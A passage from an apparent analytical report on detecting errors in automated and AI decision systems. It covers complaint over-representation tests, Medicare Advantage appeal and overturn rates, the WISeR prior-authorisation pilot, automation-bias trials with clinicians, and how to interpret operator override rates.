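|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy debt ratios | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
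| Applicants with the worst ratios | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

At both levels, the test found groups with a clearly raised risk, even when most reports came from people whose refusals the researchers didn't count as harmful. But raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the number of reports needed for a flag by a factor of 11 to 26. With the most helpful reporting pattern, one of the 100 orderings hadn't produced a flag after 40,000 reports. The exact Z-test didn't produce a flag in any of the orderings.

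Hundreds of reports may also be hard to get. If only 2.4% of wrongly refused applicants complained, as in the earlier invented example, and nobody else did, 638 reports would require more than 26,000 wrongful refusals. A national regulator might receive that many reports, but a small lender would not.

Distorted reporting did lead one test to flag groups that were hardly worse off than anyone else. When complaints came mostly from people with the worst debt ratios and β was 1.6, the approximate Z-test raised its first flag after an average of 271 reports, and the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. The average was 1.47 at β = 1.4 and 1.58 at β = 1.8, so the low figure may be a quirk of that setting or even a misprint. It is possible in theory, though, because one group in this simulation filed 2.7 times as many reports per harmful refusal as the average. A group flagged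 at β = 1.6 could therefore have a relative risk as low as 1.6/2.7, or about 0.6.

### When the assumptions fail

The bank needs to know each group's share of the population. If Supplier A has recently won new customers and now covers 30% of applicants, then 35% of reports is only slightly more than its share of applicants. The bank can look up these shares in its own records, but an outside organisation may have to estimate them. In the vaccine experiment, the researchers had no population figures for each combination of age and sex, so they estimated them by multiplying each age group's share by each sex's share.

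Differences in reporting are a harder problem, because the bank can't calculate *b* from the reports alone. The rates at which people reported problems with New York's street trees differed threefold between areas. If one group of applicants might report at three times the average rate, the bank couldn't conclude anything about that group's risk unless it was over-represented among the reports by a factor of more than three.

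A flag can be evidence of harm, but the test can also miss a harmed group that rarely reports, so the lack of a flag doesn't show that a group is safe. Suppose applicants who speak little English send a third of the average number of reports per wrongful refusal. Even if they were wrongly refused at twice the average rate, they would send only two-thirds of their expected share of reports, and the test wouldn't flag them.

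Finally, the tests assume that reports are independent of each other. One person who files many reports, like the doctor who wrote so much of the note-taking feedback, can violate that assumption. Counting each person once would help, but it would also discard reports of any new problems that the same person noticed later.

### Publicity and coordinated reports

A news story can cause a surge of reports even if the model hasn't changed. If the story makes all applicants equally more likely to report, each group's share of the reports stays the same, and the over-representation test is unaffected. But a story about a bank refusing women may prompt more women to complain, and the test could then flag women even if their risk is average.

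When complaints rise, the dates of the disputed decisions can help to show whether the cause is a new fault or more publicity. If a change in Supplier A's data in March caused a fault, the extra complaints should concern decisions from March onwards. A news story in April would probably also bring in complaints about refusals from the previous year.

False reports can be more damaging. Suppose the bank has 100 genuine reports, of which 20 come from Supplier A's applicants, the expected number. With the exact Z-test and the earlier settings, adding 39 false reports from that group would be enough to flag the group. The statistical guarantee covers false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by false reports. Dai, Raji and colleagues acknowledge this danger and compare it to review bombing, in which many people post hostile reviews of a product.

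A surge in complaints can be hard to interpret, as the CFPB's database shows. The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, more than double the previous year's total, and 88% of them concerned credit reporting, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). In 2019 there were only about 150,000 credit-reporting complaints. In June 2026 the CFPB attributed the increase to credit-repair companies, social media influencers, AI tools that file complaints for people, and businesses that dispute accurate information. It concluded that it could not rely on the data to reflect consumers' actual experiences.

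The National Consumer Law Center disagrees and attributes the numbers to widespread errors in credit files and frustration with how companies handle disputes, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB announces major overhaul of consumer complaint system* (2026). Both explanations may be partly right. The three national credit bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints in 2025 with non-monetary relief, up from 1.3 million in 2024, and reported correcting or deleting more inaccurate entries than before. That suggests many complaints had some merit. But the CFPB found that companies had used the "non-monetary relief" category inconsistently, so the 2.1 million figure isn't a reliable count of justified complaints.

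The Bureau now requires people who create online accounts to verify an email address and a mobile number, and plans to check postal addresses. This should make mass false reporting harder, but the Law Center warns that it will also deter people with genuine complaints. If it deters some groups more than others, it will widen differences in reporting between groups, which must stay small for the over-representation test to work.

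### Finding themes in free text

The over-representation test needs categories, but people often describe a new problem in their own words before anyone has created a category for it. Software can group similar descriptions, commonly by converting each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then clustering the texts by those numbers. A language model can suggest a name for each cluster based on examples from it. Anthropic's Clio system does this with conversations between users and its Claude models. Clio analyses ordinary conversations as well as bad ones, so it describes how people use the model more than what they complain about.

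Grouping reports can also reveal changes over time. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tracks themes in posts on a Reddit forum and compares them with the dates of model and product releases. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers found that someone following the posts could have spotted the trend almost as it happened. But forum posts can't show how common such use was, or whether the new model caused the increase.

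Clustering reports doesn't provide the statistical guarantees of a sequential test. The study of doctors' note-taking software, for example, grouped its comments only in hindsight. An analyst who finds a striking cluster and then tests it on the same reports is likely to overstate the evidence, because the cluster may stand out by chance. It is safer to define a category, such as "wrong income", from one month's reports and test it only on later ones.

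When a problem is rare, sorting mistakes can account for most of the reports in its category. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 reports concern a wrong income. A language model correctly identifies 18 of them but also puts 5% of the other 980 reports, or 49, in the same category. Of the 67 reports in the category, 73% don't belong there, so someone at the bank needs to read a sample before acting on the count.

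Outsiders can do this work only if they can read the complaints. In August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing consumers' written accounts, which it called a "less-than-representative sample of one-sided experiences". Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives and data visualizations* (2026) adds that some complaints had named the wrong company, and that many in the industry saw publication as an attempt to shame them. These are good reasons not to treat a single account as proven. But without new accounts, outside researchers will find it much harder to spot a problem that doesn't yet have a category.

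## What do appeals and overturned decisions reveal about the error rate?

Unlike a complaint, an appeal usually leads to a second decision, in which a reviewer looks at the case again and records whether the first decision stands. The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse wholly or in part. It is not an error rate, because most people never appeal and reviewers can reverse a decision that was right on the information available at the time.

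Some of the largest published figures come from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. More than half of its members are in Medicare Advantage, where private insurers provide the cover and doctors must get the insurer's approval before providing many services, a process known as prior authorisation. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials in full or in part.

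Some insurers use AI to review requests, but these figures are totals for each Medicare contract and do not separate decisions made with AI from other decisions. Nobody can therefore calculate a model's error rate from them. The arithmetic of appeals is still the same whether a person or a model made the first decision.

### What the figures leave open

Out of every 1,000 denials, patients and doctors appealed 115. Insurers reversed 93 of these and upheld 22. Nobody knows what would have happened to the other 885. If they would all have survived an appeal, only the 93 would fall, or 9.3% of denials. If none would have survived, 978 would fall, or 97.8%. With *a* as the share of denials that people appeal and *r* as the overturn rate:

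*a* × *r* ≤ share of denials that would fall on appeal ≤ *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*)

The width of this range is 1 − *a*, the share of denials that nobody appealed. A higher overturn rate raises both ends by the same amount. At Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, patients and doctors appealed only 1.6% of denials and won 51% of those appeals, so the range runs from 0.8% to 99.2%.

Neither end is a good estimate. The low end assumes that every patient with a winnable case appealed, and the high end assumes that no one else had a losing one. Using the overturn rate itself, 80.7%, assumes that people appeal good and bad denials equally often. Two invented situations show how much depends on this. Both produce the Medicare figures exactly, and in both the appeal always reaches the right answer:

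| Per 1,000 denials | Few wrong denials | Many wrong denials |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong denials that people appeal | 93 (47%) | 93 (12%) |
| Correct denials | 800 | 200 |
| Correct denials that people appeal | 22 (3%) | 22 (11%) |

In the first situation, wrongly denied patients are about 17 times as likely to appeal as correctly denied ones, perhaps because their doctors recognise a strong case. In the second, the two groups are almost equally likely to appeal. An insurer looking only at its appeals couldn't tell which situation it was in, even though the second has four times as many wrong denials.

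The evidence is mixed on whether people mainly appeal when they have a strong case. KFF's 2022 figures for traditional Medicare, where the government pays for care directly and few services need prior approval, are consistent with this. People appealed only 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals. They appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. But among the large Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate and the lowest overturn rate.

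The trend in Medicare Advantage is also evidence against the low end of the range. The share of denials appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, while the overturn rate stayed above 80%. If the people who appealed in 2019 had already included nearly everyone with a winnable case, the extra appeals should have failed more often. However, the denials may have changed over those years, and the trend provides little information about the 88.5% of denials that were not appealed in 2024.

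People also give up for reasons unrelated to the strength of their case. Patients who appealed a denied place in a skilled nursing facility waited about six days for a decision, and 17% waited ten days or more, according to the Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*. Many wait in a hospital bed. The advocacy group regularly hears from people who can't wait that long or don't know how to start an appeal.

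Like complaints, appeals miss errors in a person's favour, so they show nothing about mistakes among the 48.7 million requests that insurers approved in full.

### When 95% of appeals succeed

The US health department inspector general's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026) covers requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 for care in skilled nursing facilities. These facilities provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

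The inspector general concluded that some patients had initially been refused care they needed, and expressed concern about the denials that nobody appealed. The overturn rate is certainly alarming, but it can be a poor way to decide which service has the biggest problem. A companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two more intensive kinds of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives the rates for all three, from which the last two columns follow:

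| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Denials that would fall on appeal | Known reversals per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% | 2 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% | 7 |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% | 8 |

Patients who request a place in a long-term care hospital are about four times as likely to get a denial that the insurer later reverses as patients who request skilled nursing, even though long-term care hospitals have the lowest overturn rate in the table. This is because insurers deny a far larger share of the requests for long-term care hospitals, and patients appeal a larger share of those denials.

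One contractor, naviHealth, processed half of the skilled-nursing requests and denied 14% of them. Insurers overturned 97% of its denials that were appealed. According to the Medicare Rights Center, the health news outlet STAT has reported that naviHealth uses AI to examine people's care needs, but the inspector general's summary doesn't show which denials AI influenced. naviHealth's overturn rate also wasn't much higher than the rate for other denials, which was about 92% if patients appealed both groups about equally often.

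### Why insurers reverse decisions

KFF points out that a reversal may simply mean the first request was incomplete. Suppose a hospital requests a nursing place but forgets to attach the physiotherapist's notes. The insurer denies the request, then approves it on appeal once the hospital supplies the notes. Both decisions can be right given the information available at the time. If half of the 93 reversals in every 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials happened this way, only about 46 would be errors based on the original file. So at least 9.3% of denials would be overturned if all were appealed, but the share that were wrong when the insurer made them could be lower.

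The high end isn't a firm maximum for errors either. Some of the 22 upheld denials may have been wrong, because a later reviewer can repeat the first reviewer's mistake.

An insurer may also reverse a denial to avoid a longer dispute. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. If that reviewer overturns the denial, the decision counts against the plan's star rating, Medicare's public quality score. KFF suggests that if insurers expect few appeals, they may prefer to reverse denials for the people who do appeal. UnitedHealth, which owns naviHealth, reversed 99.7% of the skilled-nursing denials that patients appealed, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* (Becker's). Because UnitedHealth reversed nearly all of them, its reversals don't distinguish wrong denials from correct ones and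 can't show how many were wrong.

### Why the 2025 rate looks lower

The overturn rate for 2025 was 67%, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The 2024 rate was almost 14 points higher, but the difference can't be read as a decline because the two rates come from different sources. The 2024 data are counts that insurers submitted to Medicare. For 2025, KFF collected percentages that insurers had posted on their websites under a new rule. The 2025 rate covers only standard, non-urgent requests to the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers, which cover 69% of members.

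KFF also weighted the 2025 percentages by each insurer's membership, since insurers didn't have to publish the number of appeals. This can give a very different result from weighting by appeals. Suppose two insurers have equal membership, and one reverses 90% of 90,000 appeals while the other reverses 40% of 10,000. Together they reverse 85% of all appeals, but the average weighted by membership is 65%. Kaiser reversed 40% in 2025, the lowest share of the six. If its members still appealed as rarely as in 2024, Kaiser would have little effect on the share of all appeals reversed but a much larger effect on the weighted average.

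The same analysis found lower overturn rates in two other markets, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. Upheld denials in these markets don't automatically go to an outside reviewer, unlike in Medicare Advantage. The inspector general has suggested that this may explain part of the gap, because Medicare Advantage insurers have more reason to look closely at a denial before upholding it. If so, two insurers could make equally good first decisions and report very different overturn rates. The reasons for reversals would have helped test this explanation, but insurers didn't have to publish them.

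### Medicare's AI pilot

On 1 January 2026, traditional Medicare began a payment pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. Six technology companies use AI and other tools to review requests for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. A clinician must review every refusal.

A doctor can't directly appeal a company's refusal of a request. The law firm DLA Piper says in *CMS launches WISeR Model* (2026) that the doctor can appeal only after performing the procedure anyway, billing Medicare and having the claim denied. A doctor can also skip the request, in which case the company reviews the claim before payment and the doctor can appeal a denial. *Record* (2026), congress.wiki's copy of Senate proceedings, describes the same two routes. In both, the doctor has to treat the patient first and risk not being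 paid.

After a request is refused, the doctor can resubmit it to the company with more documents, as often as necessary. Noridian's *WISeR Connection* (2026), a newsletter from a Medicare claims contractor, tells doctors to do this and says appeals are only for denied claims. The appeal figures will therefore leave out most of what happens after a refusal.

Suppose the companies refuse 1,000 requests. Doctors resubmit 400 with more documents, and the companies approve 300 of them. Doctors go ahead with 50 of the remaining 700 procedures, appeal 20 of the denied claims and win 10. The overturn rate is 50%, based on 20 appeals. It leaves out the 300 refusals that the companies reversed after resubmission, and the 650 patients who didn't get the procedure through Medicare and so had no denied claim to appeal.

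#### Payment for refusals that stand

The companies earn a share of the savings from their refusals. According to the *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the payment for a refused request starts from the average cost of that service in the region. The agency then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for quality. The company gets nothing for a refusal that it reverses on resubmission or that is overturned on appeal, and may have to return money it has already received.

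That penalty matters only if wrong refusals get reversed. In 2022, before the pilot, people appealed 6.4% of denied requests in traditional Medicare and won 28.7% of those appeals, so appeals overturned fewer than 2% of denials. At that rate, a WISeR company would keep its payment for about 98% of refusals. Resubmissions should lower this figure, perhaps by a lot. But the company that decides on a resubmitted request loses its payment if it approves the request.

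CMS argues that the design encourages accurate decisions from the start. The company bears the cost of every resubmission and gets at most one payment per patient for a given service. The agency also audits decisions and can cut a company's pay or remove it from the pilot. Low quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%, however, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the agency (EFF, 2026).

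#### The October 2026 records

The group published more than 800 further pages on 27 October (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*). *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters among them that the agency sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, when the limit was three. The agency had learned that Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. It told Virtix Health, in Washington state, that doctors had complained of blank or incomplete letters, and that the company's "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the guidance.

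A doctor who gets no letter, or a blank one, may not know about the refusal or what evidence is missing. A low number of resubmissions and appeals in those months would therefore not be evidence that the refusals were sound.

The letters don't establish that the refusals were wrong, or that patients lost care they needed. Genzeon took responsibility and blamed most of the backlog on problems it had since fixed. Zyter called its problems technical and said they hadn't affected clinical review. Hanson found no written reply from Virtix in the release. Earlier records showed Virtix had denied more requests than it approved in the first three months. Virtix may have refused too many requests, or doctors in Washington may have been requesting a lot of care that Medicare doesn't cover.

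According to EFF, the fourth company, Innovaccer in Ohio, told the agency before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. Anyone calculating its error rate would have to leave out those approvals, because they don't reflect how well its AI works.

Thirty-one House Democrats have asked CMS for figures on appeals and overturned decisions in WISeR, its Medicare prior authorization pilot, and asked when it will share the first audit's findings (*31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*, Becker's).

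### Checking the same records twice

An appeal can also fail to detect an error because the reviewer relies on the same faulty information. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand (about US$23) a month to people with no income. The government automatically checks applicants' bank accounts and official databases. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that any bank deposit could count as income, even a loan or money held for someone else. The article doesn't establish that the checks used machine learning.

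Applicants could appeal only online, which excluded people without internet access. The article doesn't establish whether reviewers went back to the same bank and database records, and how well the appeals reveal errors depends on this. Suppose the checks refuse 1,000 people, including 300 whose only deposit was a loan, and all 300 appeal. If reviewers repeat the bank check, they find the same deposit and uphold every refusal, so the overturn rate is zero even though 30% of the refusals were wrong. If applicants can submit the loan agreement and a person reads it, the overturn rate could be 100%.

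In January 2025 the High Court ruled that several of the grant's regulations were unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated checks. The government appealed, and in August 2026 the case was awaiting a hearing in the Supreme Court of Appeal. The number of recipients had fallen from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million by 2022, which the article attributes to the new application process. The fall doesn't show how many of the people who stopped receiving the grant were still eligible, but it is a warning sign that might not have shown up in an overturn rate at all.

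### Making appeals more informative

A deployer can learn much more from a reversal if it records the reason. These are the main possibilities, using the bank from the earlier loan example:

| Reason for the reversal | Example | Where the fault probably lies |
|---|---|---|
| New facts | The applicant has paid off a debt since she applied | Nowhere, unless the form should have asked for something |
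| Wrong data | The bank treated fortnightly pay as monthly pay | The data feed or its conversion |
| Model error | The data were right, but the score was far too high | The model |
| Wrong rule | Someone set the approval threshold too low | The decision rules |
| Concession | The bank approves the loan to end the dispute | Unknown |

To separate new facts from errors, the reviewer can decide the case on the original file before opening new documents. An engineer can then run the same version of the model on the corrected data. If the applicant's true income brings her score below the bank's threshold, wrong data caused the refusal. If the model still refuses her on a complete and accurate file, and the reviewer would approve her, the problem is more likely to be in the model or the threshold. The bank can run these checks only if it has kept the original inputs, the score and the model version.

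Some of this recording may become routine in Medicare Advantage. A data-collection form for insurers in omb.report's *Service Level Data Collection for Initial Determinations and Appeals* covers the result of each appeal, the rationale for it, whether the first denial was for lack of medical necessity, whether a physician reviewed the appeal, and whether an outside vendor took part in the decision. Medicare began a pilot of more detailed reporting in 2026 and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027, according to KFF. The HHS inspector general has recommended regularly collecting data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor, and still lists that recommendation as unimplemented.

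Breaking appeals down by model version can reveal a fault introduced by an update, but the overturn rate alone may be misleading. Suppose two versions of the bank's model each handle 10,000 applications. The old one refuses 1,000 people, of whom 100 appeal and 60 win. The new one refuses 2,000, of whom 300 appeal and 150 win. The overturn rate has fallen from 60% to 50%, which looks like an improvement, but reversals have risen from 60 to 150. The bank should therefore track refusals, appeals and reversals together. It should also assign each reversal to the version that made the original decision, and count appeals over the same length of time after refusal for both versions.

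Unequal appeal rates distort comparisons between groups, just as unequal reporting rates do. For example, a bank's refused applicants who speak little English might appeal 3% of the time, while other refused applicants appeal 12% of the time. If both groups win 80% of their appeals, the bank reverses 2.4% of refusals in the first group and 9.6% in the second, but the true error rate could be higher in either group.

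Only a review of denials that nobody appealed can narrow the range much. If the Medicare insurers reviewed a random sample of these and found that 20% would be overturned, the estimated error rate for all denials would be 9.3% + 88.5% × 0.2, or 27%. The reviewers would have to ask patients and doctors for missing documents, as happens in an appeal, because otherwise they would find only the errors visible in the file.

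## How well do operators catch a model's mistakes in individual cases?

An operator can catch a mistake before it harms the applicant. A loan officer who realises that 1,477 is the applicant's pay for a fortnight, not a month, can approve her loan that afternoon. This override, a decision to depart from the model's output, corrects a single case. The officer could also supply evidence that the model or its data are failing.

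An operator can easily correct a case without reporting the model's mistake. If a bank officer types in the right income and moves on, colleagues get no warning, and the bank keeps wrongly refusing applicants whose files nobody reads closely. Unreported corrections can also hide the model's failures, because the final decisions are right and nobody complains.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

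Some of the best field evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a machine-learning tool that scores each call from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chances that a child will go into care or be the subject of another call. If the score for going into care was 18 or more, the software labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who didn't want to investigate needed a supervisor's approval.

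A technical fault made some database queries wrongly return zero, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen and done. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

Workers investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled so by mistake. The difference was larger when the error understated the risk. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30% of the others. The results supported these choices, as more than half of the investigated calls with an understated score led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated calls in that range.

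In this study, an error is a difference from the model's corrected score, which is only an estimate and may itself be wrong about a child. Most displayed scores were also equal or close to the corrected ones. Workers still investigated more than half of the calls mistakenly labeled mandatory, though what the caller said may have justified some of those investigations.

Workers could disagree with a score without suspecting a fault, because the case seemed worse than the number. They had heard the caller and could open the county's records, which still held the correct values. Nobody discovered the fault until some time after the launch. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers might have spotted it if the tool had displayed its inputs as well as the score. They also see a risk that workers would have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped opening the original records.

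### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Randomised trials have had less encouraging results. They mostly study automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. All participants had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the group whose recommendations included errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. The adjusted difference was 14 points. About 70% of participants chose to consult the chatbot, according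 to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The effect of each error was probably larger than 14 points, because both groups got sound advice on three of the six cases. If the groups did equally well on those three cases, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. But the trial had no group without AI advice, so some of the gap may exist because sound advice helped one group rather than because the errors harmed the other.

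In an earlier experiment that did include a baseline, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, first without a model and then with one. The trade publication McKnight's Senior Living reports that accuracy was 73.0% without AI, rose by 2.9 points with a standard model and fell by 11.3 points with a systematically biased one. A review in *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that showing clinicians visual explanations of the predictions did not eliminate the biased model's effect.

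Advice from a real model is a mixture of right and wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw a language model's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and answered again. This produced 736 pairs of answers:

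| First answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong | 110 | 105 |

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model, but they didn't always catch its mistakes. They abandoned the right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right at first and the model was wrong. Citations seem to have strongly influenced them. They kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no citation supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. These are small numbers, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers with plausible citations may also have been harder to recognise.

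*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. The researchers inserted errors into ChatGPT's advice on three of the cases. To help physicians catch the errors, the researchers also showed half of them ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged from ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating may work less well in practice, where different models may well make the same mistake. In the trial, the other models had no particular reason to share ChatGPT's errors, because the researchers had inserted them.

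Operators can also trust a model too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that examiners looking for signs of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet, disregarded the model's correct suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Encouraging more scepticism would reduce the errors operators make by trusting a model too much, but would probably make errors like these more common.

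### When operators catch more

The hotline workers had information that didn't come through the faulty queries. A loan officer with the applicant's payslip does too. But if the officer's screen shows only the income the model used, the officer also sees 1,477 and has nothing to compare it with. Operators also need to be able to use the information. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a model more when its output is harder to verify.

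An officer with 60 files to check in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, so they can't spend ten minutes comparing every application with its payslips and bank statements. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely too much on automated advice.

Experienced operators catch more of a model's mistakes than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The hotline workers had also learned to screen calls before they had scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues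 ask whether people hired after the launch would do as well.

Errors may be harder to catch when they are rare. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish trust, and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. In the two chatbot trials, half of the advice was wrong for the physicians who received errors. Deployed models are often much more accurate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). At that rate, an operator who handles 50 cases a day sees about one wrong output. An operator who constantly agrees with the model has a sensible reason to check less.

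In the pathology trial, only 12 observations met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, or one for every ten wrong predictions. We can't compare this with the other trials' results because the tasks and definitions of harm differ. None of these experiments varied the error rate while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show how much the rarity of errors affects whether operators catch them.

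Having operators judge a case before they see the model's output, as is commonly recommended, is not enough to prevent automation bias. All the physicians in the dermatology study answered first, and they still gave up about a third of their right answers when the model was wrong. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI advice improved diagnosis whether physicians used it as a first or a second opinion. The stronger reason for judging first is that it leaves a record of what the operator thought without the model.

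### Noticing that the model is failing

Operators may keep trusting an unreliable model even when they see the outcomes of their decisions. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested physicians with an AI system that wrongly classified fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment. The physicians gave the treatment to a series of these patients and saw what happened to each. Both types of patient responded equally, which showed that the classification was meaningless, but the physicians generally trusted it and struggled to learn from the evidence. In a second experiment, the treatment didn't work for anybody, and the physicians failed to realise this too.

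Analysing many cases together can reveal mistakes that nobody notices in individual cases. In 2021 a fellow at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) analysed 716,000 disability claims to evaluate a classifier that was supposed to save three to five days per claim. According to his account, described in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026), the classifier slowed claims by five days on average and complicated ones by nine weeks. An employee handling one slow claim couldn't have known how long it would have taken without the classifier. VA withdrew the tool that July, on the grounds that it probably didn't reduce waiting times.

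### What an override rate can show

The simplest statistic to collect from operators is the override rate, the share of outputs that they depart from. It depends on three quantities: the share of outputs that are wrong (*e*), the share of wrong outputs that operators override (*d*), and the share of correct outputs that they override (*f*):

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose 5% of a bank's model outputs are wrong, and its loan officers override 60% of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones. The override rate is 3.0% + 1.9% = 4.9%. The table shows how it could change:

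| Situation | Outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs overridden | Correct outputs overridden | Override rate | Outputs that are wrong and stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 5% | 60% | 2% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| Worse model | 10% | 60% | 2% | 7.8% | 4.0% |
| More sceptical new staff | 5% | 60% | 5% | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Better model | 2% | 60% | 2% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Growing deference | 5% | 30% | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.5% |

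A rise in the override rate to 7.8% could therefore mean that the model has deteriorated, that the bank has hired more sceptical officers, or that its policy has changed, for instance because managers told officers to be more generous to long-standing customers. A fall to 3.2% could mean that the model has improved or that officers are deferring to it more. In the second case, over four times as many wrong outputs go uncorrected as in the first, even though the override rate is the same.

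Breaking the override rate down by officer and date can help explain a change. If overrides rise for every officer in the week of a software update, the bank should investigate the update first, but if they rise only among officers who joined in March, it should look at how it trained them. Staff can also differ a lot in their willingness to disagree with a model. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* found that professors rejected 34% of the AI suggestions that conflicted with their first diagnosis, while senior residents rejected 16%. A change in who is on duty could therefore change the override rate without any change in the model.

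An override also doesn't prove that the model was wrong. The clinicians in the ear study rejected 104 conflicting suggestions, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of those cases. Junior residents were right in 8 of their 48. At the child-welfare hotline, workers overrode 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels, but they also overrode 34% of all mandatory labels. A reviewer who investigated every override would have spent much of the time on labels that matched the model's corrected score. Those overrides weren't necessarily mistakes, since the county expected workers to consider more than the score.

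### What to record

An override is more useful as evidence if the bank knows what the officer thought at first, why the officer disagreed, and what happened later. For the applicant with the misread payslip, the record could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement, before seeing the score | Approve | Separates real agreement from deference |
| Model's output | Refuse, 14% risk | Identifies the conflict |
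| Final decision | Approve | Identifies the override |
| Reason code | Wrong input: income | Directs the diagnosis |
| Outcome after 12 months | No missed payments | Helps to judge the override |

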